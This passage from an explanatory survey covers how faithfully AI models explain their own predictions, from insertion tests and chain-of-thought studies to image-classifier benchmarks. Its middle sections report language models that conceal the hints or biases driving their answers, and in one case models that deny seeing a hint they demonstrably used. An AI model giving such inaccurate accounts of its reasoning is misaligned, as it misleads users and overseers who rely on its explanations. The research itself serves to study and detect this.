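The second test builds a new input from the explanation. If the stated reasons are enough for the prediction, the model should give the same answer. In one task, ComVE, the model picks the sentence that makes no sense. Given "Giraffes have long necks" and "Monkeys have long necks", a model correctly picked the second and explained that "Monkeys have short necks." When the researchers replaced the giraffe sentence with this explanation, the model picked the explanation as the nonsensical sentence, explaining that "Monkeys have long necks."

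The table shows the range over four model designs, as a share of all test inputs.

| Dataset | An insertion changed the prediction | It did, and the explanation left it out | The rebuilt input changed the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67% | 31–37% | 8–10% |
| CoS-E | 57–67% | 49–59% | – |
| ComVE | 58–63% | 43–52% | 23–40% |

The e-SNLI figures in the last column are low partly because the team could rebuild fewer than half of the inputs. The prediction changed for roughly 17–24% of the inputs it could rebuild.

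The four designs used one network or two, and wrote the explanation with or without a label as input. None was consistently more faithful than the others. Models that wrote the explanation without a label, as in an explanation-first design, did slightly worse in most cases. In the two-network version, however, the second network also received the original input, so it could make its prediction without using the explanation.

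Atanasova and colleagues stress that these percentages do not measure how often explanations are unfaithful overall. An input counts as a failure if even one inserted word produces one, so trying more words would raise the figures. An inserted word can also change the prediction by changing how the model responds to other words, so an explanation that mentions those other words could be partly right. Some insertions produce odd text, such as "Nobody ardently hates paying taxes".

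An explanation can also pass the insertion test every time by repeating the whole input. *The Probabilities Also Matter* proposes checking whether explanations mention influential words more often than words with little effect. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) simplifies this to a correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes, whether the prediction changed and whether the explanation mentioned the inserted word. Suppose 20 of 100 insertions change the prediction, and the explanations mention the inserted word in 12 of those 20 cases and 48 of the other 80. The model passes the original test in 12 of 20 cases, but the correlation is 0 because the explanations mention 60% of the inserted words whether or not they change the prediction. Researchers now use both kinds of test on large language models.

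## Large language models that explain their own answers

WT5 and its predecessors learned to write explanations from examples that people had written for training. Current large language models need neither this extra training nor a special architecture. A user can ask one to classify a review and give its reasons, and the same network writes both the classification and the reasons, one word or part of a word at a time. Researchers call the stated reasons a self-explanation.

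Self-explanations are easy to get, but they lack the guarantees of some earlier designs. They don't add up to a logit, as a BagNet's patch scores do, and nothing limits what information the model can use when it answers.

### Reasons before or after the answer

A model can write step-by-step reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before its answer. That text becomes part of the input the model uses to generate the answer, so the reasoning can affect it. An explanation written after the answer cannot have caused it. Sun treats the two as separate forms of explanation.

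Whether a model writes its explanation before or after its answer doesn't by itself determine whether the explanation is faithful. If the reasoning comes first, the answer may still not depend on it, because the model also has the original question. The model may also have computed its answer early and then generated reasoning to support it. An explanation written after the answer could be accurate if the model had some way of reporting what caused its answer.

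Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, write a long chain of thought before every answer. Their developers train them with reinforcement learning, mostly by rewarding correct final answers. The final response may contain its own shorter explanation, which can be more or less faithful than the chain of thought.

### Early tests of written reasoning

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading suggestions, such as a user's opinion about the answer, to the questions they gave language models. Models of that time, such as GPT-3.5, often switched to the suggested answer and wrote reasoning that supported it without mentioning the suggestion (Chua and Evans, 2025, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*).

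In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the model's reasoning instead of the question. On one problem, the answer clearly depended on the written steps. The problem stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the middle of its reasoning, the model got 6%, which was not among the choices, and picked 4.67%.

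In one study, a language model's answers often didn't depend on the reasoning it wrote first. Researchers cut the reasoning short at different points and asked for an answer straight away. On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% for algebra problems. The model got 96% of the easiest science questions right with or without reasoning, while reasoning raised its algebra score from 28% to 43%. The model probably relied on the written steps when it couldn't solve a problem without them. On most tasks, larger models relied on them less.

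Even reasoning that determines the answer could contain hidden information, for example encoded in the model's choice of words. Lanham and colleagues found no sign of such encoding, since rewording the reasoning hardly affected accuracy.

### Whether reasoning models mention the hints they use

Chua and Evans repeated the suggestion test on reasoning models in 2025. They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint, and kept the cases where the hint made the model switch to the suggested answer. A second model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, and repeating the hint alone did not count.

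One hint was a Stanford professor's opinion. Another was a black square next to one option, after several examples in which the square marked the correct answer. The table gives the percentage of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint.

| Hint | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best non-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
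| Black square | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| Long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| Earlier answer falsely attributed to the model | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

When the user simply objected and asked "Are you sure?", almost no model acknowledged that this was why it changed its answer.

The reasoning models did much better than the others, perhaps because developers had trained them differently. Older models learned partly from scores for the whole response, including the reasoning. Chua and Evans asked GPT-4o to score pairs of responses in this way, and it strongly preferred those that left out the hint. This evidence is indirect because Chua and Evans had no access to the scoring models that developers used.

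Another 2025 study, by Yanda Chen and colleagues, found lower rates. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25% of the time in that study, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young ran a similar test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size.

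How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged 79.4% of hints that supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of hints claiming that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its rate in the earlier study, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was different, and the model may have changed. A companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases and got rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. The ranking of models also changed, with Qwen3.5-27B first of the 12 under the most generous method and seventh under the strictest.

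Young also searched the models' reasoning traces and final responses for keywords related to the hints. The traces mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases and the final responses in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but a short final response leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a user who reads only the final response will usually not learn about the hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier findings of a worse problem than omission, in which models denied seeing any hint while demonstrably using it.

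Models' explanations leave out naturally occurring influences as well as artificially planted hints. In one example from *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to say which of two people was acting calmly and reasonably. Its answers showed a gender bias, but its explanations never mentioned gender. GPT-3.5 had the opposite bias and didn't mention it either.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

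Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A few sentences can't include everything that influenced a large network's answer. The small Llama and Gemma models they tested failed the hint test at least 80% of the time. But in many settings, replacing the failed reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, so the model had been using some of it.

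They also sampled many responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint. If c of n sampled responses mention it, this chance is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. For one of the three models, it approached 90% with 16 responses when the hint was a professor's opinion. For black squares and hints hidden in the question's formatting code, extra responses made little difference.

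Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is really incompleteness. However, the measure rises with k whenever a model mentions the hint some of the time. If 5 of 20 responses mention it, the chance of finding at least one mention is 25% with one response, which is all a user normally sees, and 72% with four.

Their third argument is more convincing. A hint can change the reasoning, which can then change the answer, without the hint ever appearing in the text. In an example from Chua and Evans, the question was which culture had been known as the temple-mound builders. The correct answer is Mississippian, but the prompt included a hint that a professor favoured Hohokam. In one response, the model stated that the Hohokam were associated with the temple-mound builders and chose that answer. This false statement may well have caused the model to choose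 Hohokam. If so, the reasoning would be faithful in one sense, but a reader would still think the answer came from knowledge of archaeology and not from the professor.

### Predicting a model's other answers

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* instead tests simulatability, or whether a self-explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. The team tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on questions from seven datasets covering topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Each of the 7,000 test pairs consisted of two cases, such as two patients of different ages, and most pairs differed in no more than two features. Except in the moral dilemmas, both cases came from real data, which avoids the odd sentences that result from inserting random words.

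Five other language models acted as observers and predicted the answer to the second case, with and without the explanation of the first. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

In the earlier example of simulatability, the rise from 70% to 78% is a normalised gain of 0.08/0.30, or about 27%. Every model's explanations raised the observers' accuracy, with increases of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and normalised gains of 11.0% to 36.5%.

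A good explanation from any source might help, so the team replaced some self-explanations with those of a model that had given the same answer but came from another family. The table shows the normalised gain for the top three models in each family.

| Model family | Own explanations | Another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
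| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations did better than an outside model's explanations in every family, which the team interprets as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Most of these models could have drawn on their own reasoning traces, but the Gemma models, which don't produce any, still had a small advantage. The outside model's explanations achieved about 90% of the gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from a sensible account of the case, which another model can write without information about what happened inside the first.

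For each model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to a wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the team swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, again sparing the women. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Moral dilemmas had the lowest average gain of the seven datasets, at 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes.

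Some wrong predictions were unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. The team estimated that a perfect observer would have reached a normalised gain of 77.8% for one of the Qwen models, compared with the 35.6% reached using its explanations. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%. The score is an average, so it gives little assurance about any single explanation.

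### Self-written reasons against measured importance

The June 2026 paper *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compares self-explanations with a post-hoc method. Three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The post-hoc method altered parts of each passage, measured how much the answer changed, and reported the most important part in a fixed sentence beginning "The model mainly relies on". GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

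| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Post-hoc result, reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Reasoning written before the answer helped most. Pointing to the most important sentence helped much more than writing an explanation afterwards, and fluent wording seems to have added nothing.

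The large gain from prior reasoning doesn't show that the reasoning was equally faithful. Llama's reasoning still added 18.2 points on average when GPT-5 mini used it to predict the other two models' answers. Most of its value therefore came from information about the passage, not about Llama. Two questions on one passage often overlap, so reasoning about the first can help predict the answer to the second.

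Post-hoc methods did better on another task, deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) reports that self-explanations were fluent and took little computation but were only weakly faithful, while post-hoc explanations were considerably more reliable but took far more computation. The paper's compromise uses the self-explanation to choose what the post-hoc method examines first, which reduces computation without lowering quality.

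### Do the usual tests suit language models?

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that they don't. Their position paper, published in July, is mainly about tests that edit the input and compare the model's answers. They raise three problems:

- A language model can give different answers and explanations to exactly the same input, so a change may have nothing to do with the edit.
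- Removing a comma can change the answer, so two inputs that look alike to a person may not be alike to the model.
- A model may answer from what it learned in training. It may still call a review positive after a tester has removed every positive word.

Testing is still possible despite the first two problems, but it needs better controls. A tester can repeat each run and compare the edit's effect with that of harmless edits. In the third case the test partly succeeds, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge, because an unchanged answer is evidence against an explanation that cited the removed words.

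They also argue that a model has no access to the process that produced its answer, so its explanation is unlikely to describe that process. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found an advantage for self-explanations, which is evidence against the strongest version of this claim, though the advantage was small. Herrewijnen and colleagues omit simulatability because they consider it rooted in faithfulness and plausibility.

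They propose judging self-explanations by whether they help people act, for example by giving a doctor arguments for and against a diagnosis. The doctor can weigh such arguments without knowing how the model works. But they also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still requires a way to test faithfulness.

### An input-editing test from start to finish

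*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a test. In the input, Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model must choose whether the reason was "to be helpful" or "to take credit". The counts below are invented, and the repeated runs and the control are added here to address the first two problems above.

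1. Run the original question 20 times. The model answers "to be helpful" 18 times.
2. Insert one word, so that Jordan "secretly stayed late", and run it another 20 times. The model now answers "to take credit" 16 times.
3. As a control, insert "on Tuesday" instead. The model answers "to be helpful" 17 times, so neither randomness nor the mere presence of extra words can easily account for the change in step 2.
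4. Read the explanations for the 16 changed answers. One that says secrecy suggests Jordan wanted the credit passes. One that calls staying late generous, or doesn't mention secrecy, fails.
5. Repeat the procedure with many other insertions, including ones that don't change the answer.

The last step catches a model that simply mentions every unusual word. Suppose the tester tries 100 insertions and takes one explanation for each.

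| | Explanation mentions the insertion | Explanation leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion changed the answer | 40 | 10 |
| Answer stayed the same | 10 | 40 |

The correlation between changing the answer and appearing in the explanation is

(40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 0.6

Even a correlation of 1 would not show that the model had observed its own reasoning. "Secretly" stands out in the sentence, so anyone who saw the sentence and the answer "to take credit" could guess that the word led to that answer. Another language model could probably pass the same test by guessing which words influenced this model's answers.

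The test also covers only the inserted word. The model might favour whichever option comes second, or react to the name Jordan, and an explanation that mentioned neither would still pass. An explanation can also name the right word but describe its role incorrectly. The model may associate "secretly" with bad motives in general rather than with hiding work to claim it later. To check, a tester could write that Jordan "stayed late without telling anyone". If secrecy itself was the reason, the answer should still be "to take credit".

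### Training on constructed explanations

A test of faithfulness can also supply training data. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) constructed explanations from the model's own behaviour instead of asking people to write them. They hid each word of an input in turn to find its comprehensiveness score, and the word with the highest score became the basis for explanations in three styles. For "I hate waking up early", which the model classified as negative, the explanations were as follows:

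- Naming the word: "hate"
- Hiding the word: the same sentence with "hate" blacked out
- Reversing the prediction: "I love waking up early"

Doi and colleagues trained the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu 2 on 50,000 such explanations at a time. An explanation counted as faithful if making the edit it implied changed the model's prediction. These are the results for the larger model on the sentiment of short social media posts.

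| Style | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the word | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Hiding the word | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Reversing the prediction | 30.3% | 59.5% |

The first two scores could hardly have been much higher, because the constructed explanations in these styles passed only 30.4% of the time. Hiding any single word usually leaves the prediction unchanged, so the test marks many explanations as unfaithful even when they name the most influential word.

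The gains carried over between styles, so a model trained only to name the word also became better at hiding it and at reversing the prediction. They carried over less easily to new tasks. Training on sentiment in the naming style raised scores by 7.2 percentage points on sentence pairs like those in e-SNLI and by 4.4 points on news topics, but the other two styles gave no reliable improvement on new tasks. The naming style was also the only one with consistent gains when explanations could contain several words.

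Training didn't always help, even on the same task. The smaller model's score for naming the word on news topics fell from 24.8% to 19.9%. Doi and colleagues also used nearly the same procedure to build the explanations and to test them, so a higher score may partly reflect training for the test.

### Rewarding the model for naming what changed its answer

Cheah and colleagues train models to explain their answers in full sentences instead of single words. They insert a word or a biased hint, such as a teacher's opinion, and record whether it changes the answer. The model then writes 16 explanations of its new answer. Each gets a reward of 1 if it mentions an insertion that changed the answer or leaves out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. Training makes the rewarded explanations more likely.

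Half of the training examples contain an insertion that changed the answer. A model that mentioned every insertion, or none, would therefore get an average reward of only 0.5.

Before training, the correlation between influence and mention was close to 0 for both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B. After training, the correlation for inserted words rose to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. With biased hints, the best score was 0.664, and one model reached 0.691 on datasets it had not trained on.

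Training on one kind of insertion did little for the other. Llama scored 0.178 on biased hints after training only on inserted words. Training only on biased hints didn't carry over to inserted words, and neither direction worked for Qwen. A model trained this way may therefore still leave out influences unlike those in its training.

The team also tried ordinary training on yes-or-no questions about whether an insertion had changed the answer. The models became much better at answering these questions, but their explanations didn't improve. They often still wrote that the inserted word had no effect, so identifying an influence and reporting it in an explanation seem to be separate skills.

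Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions mattered to each model before training and never updated these records, but the final test uses the trained model's own answers. This makes the gains harder to interpret, because some of the improvement could come from answers that shifted to match the old records rather than from better explanations. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, which are less likely to mention the wrong thing but give the reader less information.

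### When the network has the information but the text does not

*Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) presents a more extreme case of this gap. The models read a computer program and produced a prose explanation, along with short labels for properties such as running time. A separate program, the verifier, supplied the correct labels. During training, a small classifier also predicted these labels from the model's internal values for the explanation, and an extra loss term rewarded the model when the classifier was right.

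The extra term worked as intended, raising the rate at which the classifier recovered the verifier's labels from 28.6% to 98.6%. Ananthula and Kumarappan call this agreement coupling. A developer who saw only the 98.6% figure might conclude that the explanations were based on verified facts.

The prose was still wrong. In one case, the model correctly labeled the running time of selection sort, which repeatedly finds the smallest remaining item in a list and moves it into place, as growing with the square of the list's length. But its explanation read "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass" and gave a running time that grows only in proportion to the length. In a follow-up with GPT-2, an older and very small language model, coupling reached 100%, but the prose gave the right running time in only about 18% of the cases reviewed, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among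 the three possible classes.

Weighting the extra term up to 10,000 times as heavily did not improve the prose, because the term rewards information inside the network rather than the words it outputs. Ananthula and Kumarappan suggest rewarding the model when the verifier confirms the generated text, much as Cheah and colleagues reward explanations based on what the explanations mention.

The training data was also partly responsible because it deliberately paired programs with explanations that didn't match them, which in effect taught the models to describe the wrong program. The experiment shows that a researcher can find the correct facts inside a network while its written explanation describes something else. Because of the mismatched training data, it doesn't show how often an ordinary language model would make this mistake.

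## Tests that compare the designs on the same task

Most results so far come from the people who built each model, who chose their own data and tests, so these results can't show which design gives the best explanations. A few studies have put several designs through the same test, nearly always with image classifiers.

### Birds built from five parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced a dataset of computer-drawn birds for this purpose. Every bird has the same plain body, to which a program adds a beak, eyes, wings, feet and a tail. The designs for these parts allow 2,592 combinations, and 50 randomly chosen combinations are the species. The program also varies the viewpoint, lighting and background objects. It produced 50,000 training images and 500 test images.

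The program can also redraw any bird without its beak, so a deletion test doesn't leave a hole in the picture. To familiarize the models with such birds, Hesse and colleagues removed up to five parts from the birds in half of the training images. A bird without a beak may fit several species, so during training every species that has all the remaining parts counted as equally correct.

The next problem is that the designs explain themselves in different forms. Hesse and colleagues convert each explanation into an importance value for each part. For an evidence map, this is the sum of the map's values inside the part's outline. A part counts as "important" if its value exceeds a certain share of the map's total. They then calculate three scores between 0 and 1:

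- *Completeness* measures whether the explanation picks out the parts that matter and leaves out the rest. If it picks the wings and tail, the model should predict the same species for a bird with only those parts, and a different species for a bird without them.
- *Correctness* measures whether the explanation ranks the five parts in the right order. The right order comes from removing one part at a time and recording how far the logit falls.
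- *Contrastivity* measures whether the explanation changes with the class. Suppose a bird shares its beak and tail with species X, and its wings and feet with species Y. The beak and tail should get more weight in the explanation for X than in the one for Y, and the reverse should hold for the wings and feet.

An explanation that assigned importance at random would score about 0.5 on both correctness and contrastivity.

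### The first results

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of model and explanation method. The table shows the three models with built-in explanations described in earlier sections and some of the best post-hoc results. Grad-CAM draws a map from a network's late layers, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one.

| Model and explanation | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
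|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, built-in | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| VGG-16 with Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Transformer with a method made for transformers | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| B-cos network, built-in | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| ResNet-50 with Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| ProtoPNet, built-in (later corrected) | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The BagNet ranked first. Hesse and colleagues think this could be because the model processes different parts of the image more independently. An evidence map suits such a model well because it gives each region its own value.

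The task also suits BagNets because the parts are small and a species is defined only by a list of parts, so a model can identify it without using their arrangement. The BagNet's accuracy rounded to 100%, far higher than on ImageNet.

The B-cos network's built-in explanations scored only 0.01 higher than the best post-hoc explanations of an ordinary ResNet-50. Retraining changed the mean score by up to 0.04 for some models, so this lead means little. The best post-hoc explanations of VGG-16 and the transformer scored higher than the B-cos network's built-in ones.

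### Why an exact map can get the order wrong

The BagNet's correctness of 0.76 is surprisingly low for a map that adds up exactly to the logit. The score rescales a rank correlation ρ, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

correctness = (1 + ρ) / 2

A score of 0.76 therefore corresponds to an average ρ of 2 × 0.76 − 1 = 0.52. With five parts, a map would get a ρ of 0.5 if it swapped the first part with the third and the fourth with the fifth.

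The map and the deletion test measure different things, because removing a part gives the patches that covered it new scores, which need not be 0. In this invented example, the map ranks the beak above the tail:

| Part | Contribution with the part | Contribution of the same patches without it | Drop in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Tail | 2 | −1 | 3 |

Removing the beak makes little difference because the bare face still looks a lot like this species, but removing the tail makes a large difference because the empty space behind the bird counts against the species. The map gives the contributions correctly, but a reader who used it to predict which removal would have the larger effect would choose the wrong part.

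A patch can also extend beyond a part's outline, so some of the evidence from the beak may appear on the map just outside the beak. Large parts get more of the map's total because they cover more pixels. *SIC* (Wolf, Kavak and colleagues, 2025) suggests this as a reason for low correctness scores in general. The rank correlation gives every position in the ranking equal weight, so the score can fall if the map swaps two parts that hardly matter.

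None of the 24 combinations scored above 0.79 on correctness. Hesse and colleagues suggest that existing methods are better at finding the important parts than at ranking them, or that a map is too simple a summary of a network. The test removes only one part at a time, so, like comprehensiveness, it can miss a part that the model uses when another part is enough for the prediction.

### ProtoPNet's corrected score

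ProtoPNet's original correctness score of 0.24 corresponds to a ρ of −0.52. That would mean its explanations ranked the parts in roughly the reverse of the right order, which is much worse than a random ranking. However, a mistake in the code caused most of the low score.

Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, had started with a different objection, about how the benchmark calculated importance for ProtoPNet. For most other methods, the benchmark adds up the values of a detailed map, but for ProtoPNet it used boxes around the regions that matched each prototype and gave every pixel in a box the same value. In one example, the box for a single prototype covered almost the whole bird, and the eyes got an importance of 333 although their value on the underlying similarity map was 0.

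They proposed adding up the similarity maps instead, each multiplied by its prototype's weight for the class. At first they had to rewrite the experiment and train their own models because the original code was not yet public. After its release they found the error, reported it and recalculated the scores for the original ProtoPNet. The table also includes the means, calculated here from their published figures using the benchmark's formula.

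| | As first published | Error fixed, boxes | Error fixed, similarity maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Correctness | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Contrastivity | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Mean | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Fixing the error raised the mean by about 0.21, and changing the drawing raised it by another 0.05. The network and its predictions were identical in all three columns. With similarity maps, ProtoPNet has a higher correctness score than the BagNet. A low score can therefore come from how researchers draw a model's calculation. ProtoPNet's developers had used the boxes to present its explanations to users.

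Even with the correction, ProtoPNet is not one of the best models in the comparison. Its mean is below the B-cos network's 0.82, mainly because its contrastivity score is only 0.64. That is not far above chance, so its explanations for two different species often failed to emphasise the parts that belong to each.

The underlying network also affects the scores. In Opłatek and colleagues' own models, all of which used similarity maps, average correctness was 0.73 with ResNet-50 and 0.48 with VGG-19, while contrastivity was 0.50 with ResNet-50 and 0.80 with VGG-19. The overall means were 0.64 and 0.65, so ProtoPNets with nearly the same overall score can have quite different weaknesses.

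Hesse and colleagues also found that ProtoPNet often matched image patches to prototypes that showed none of the same body parts, a problem that doesn't depend on the importance values. Of the 1,000 matched patches they examined, only 510 shared a body part with the prototype. About 26% of the patches contained no part of the bird that could distinguish species, and 18.5% contained four or five parts, so a user would struggle to see what these patches have in common with their prototypes.

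### Newer models on the same birds

Wolf and colleagues' model, SIC, combines two of the designs. It compares each image with stored training examples and uses a B-cos network to represent them, so it can trace each similarity score back to the pixels. In *Tell me why*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025) tested their own prototype model, ProtoFM, and three earlier ones. ProtoFM adds a small set of trainable layers to a large image network whose weights stay fixed. The means in this table again use the benchmark's formula.

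| Model | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIC | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| ProtoFM | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| ProtoViT | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| PIP-Net | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

Turbé and colleagues report a mean score of 0.92 for ProtoFM and conclude that it beat all 24 of the original combinations. But 0.92 matches the average of five scores, the original three plus accuracy and the model's insensitivity to background objects. On the original three alone, ProtoFM averages 0.88, and the BagNet's 0.90 is still the highest. The BagNet would also lead on the five-score average, with 0.94.

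PIP-Net's explanations are short and easy to understand because its prototypes matched the same body part every time and a typical prediction used only two of them. However, its contrastivity was zero, which means the prototypes failed to show which parts distinguished one species from another. ProtoViT scored well on contrastivity, but an average of 504 prototypes had some influence on each prediction, too many for a person to read.

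SIC's comparison still uses ProtoPNet's uncorrected scores, so it exaggerates the gap between the two models. The comparison also shows that a high FunnyBirds score indicates little about accuracy on other datasets. On ordinary photographs, dog breeds and chest X-rays, BagNets and ProtoPNets were generally less accurate than the other models that Wolf and colleagues tested.

### Deleting squares from real photographs

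Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth ran a similar test on ImageNet in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024). They divided each photograph into 16 squares, blanked out one square at a time and measured the drop in the logit. They then compared the squares' ranking by drop with their ranking by total on the map. Before the test, they trained each model further on a mixture of complete images and images with one random square missing, so that blank squares were not new to it.

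This table gives the rank correlation itself, without rescaling, so 0 means no agreement.

| Model and explanation | Rank correlation | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33, built-in | 0.797 | 68.4% |
| B-cos ResNet-50, built-in | 0.314 | 75.8% |
| ResNet-50 with the best post-hoc method | 0.255 | 76.9% |

The BagNet did even better here than on the artificial birds, where its rank correlation was 0.52. One likely reason is that the squares are larger than its 33-pixel patches, so many patches lie entirely within one square and the rest of the image hardly affects their scores.

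The B-cos map also adds up exactly to the logit, but it predicted the effect of deletion only slightly better than a post-hoc map did for an ordinary network. A BagNet also limits which pixels can affect each score, and this seems to have mattered much more than the exact sum.

That limit reduced accuracy by 7 to 9 percentage points compared with the other two models. The more accurate networks that Hesse and colleagues tested generally had maps that predicted the effects of deletions less well.

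### What people concluded from the explanations

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can use the explanations, which none of these scores measures. It recruited 950 people online, 50 for each of 19 studies, and compared BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, with Grad-CAM on an ordinary network.

In the *agreement* task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the *distinction* task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the correct one, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Kim and colleagues used bird photographs and hid the species names, because participants who knew the species could have answered without the explanation.

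| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed a correct prediction | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Believed a wrong prediction | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Picked the correct class when the model was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Picked the correct class when the model was wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | – | – |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. BagNet and ProtoPNet explanations made participants somewhat more suspicious of wrong predictions than of correct ones. On ImageNet photographs, however, participants believed BagNet's wrong predictions almost as often as its correct ones (64.4% versus 66.0%).

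When the model was wrong, which is when an explanation would be most useful, people who saw Grad-CAM maps picked the correct class about as often as they would have by guessing, and those who saw BagNet maps did only a little better.

Kim and colleagues also asked people which of the four classes the model had predicted. Participants shown BagNet maps identified the class 50.4% of the time when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, compared with 69.2% and 53.6% for those shown Grad-CAM maps. A BagNet always predicts the class whose map contains the most evidence, so its maps contain the answer. But the maps for its leading classes look much alike, and people can't add up hundreds of coloured squares by eye to detect a small difference between the totals.

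For the prototype models, participants also rated how similar each matched pair of patches looked. Their ratings had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's similarity scores (0.06) and no significant correlation with ProtoPNet's. This supports Hoffmann and colleagues' concern that the network's measure of similarity may differ from the user's.

The comparison between methods is less reliable than the general finding, because each method had its own display and its own version of the task. Kim and colleagues simplified ProtoTree so that people made only the last two decisions in the tree. For ProtoPNet, they left out most of the technical details and focused on the matched patches. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that hiding the similarity values misrepresents how such models work, and that people are unreliable when rating vague qualities on a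 fine scale. The participants were also not bird experts, whereas the ophthalmologists in the eye-screening study knew what a lesion looks like and could check each of the sparse BagNet's boxes themselves.

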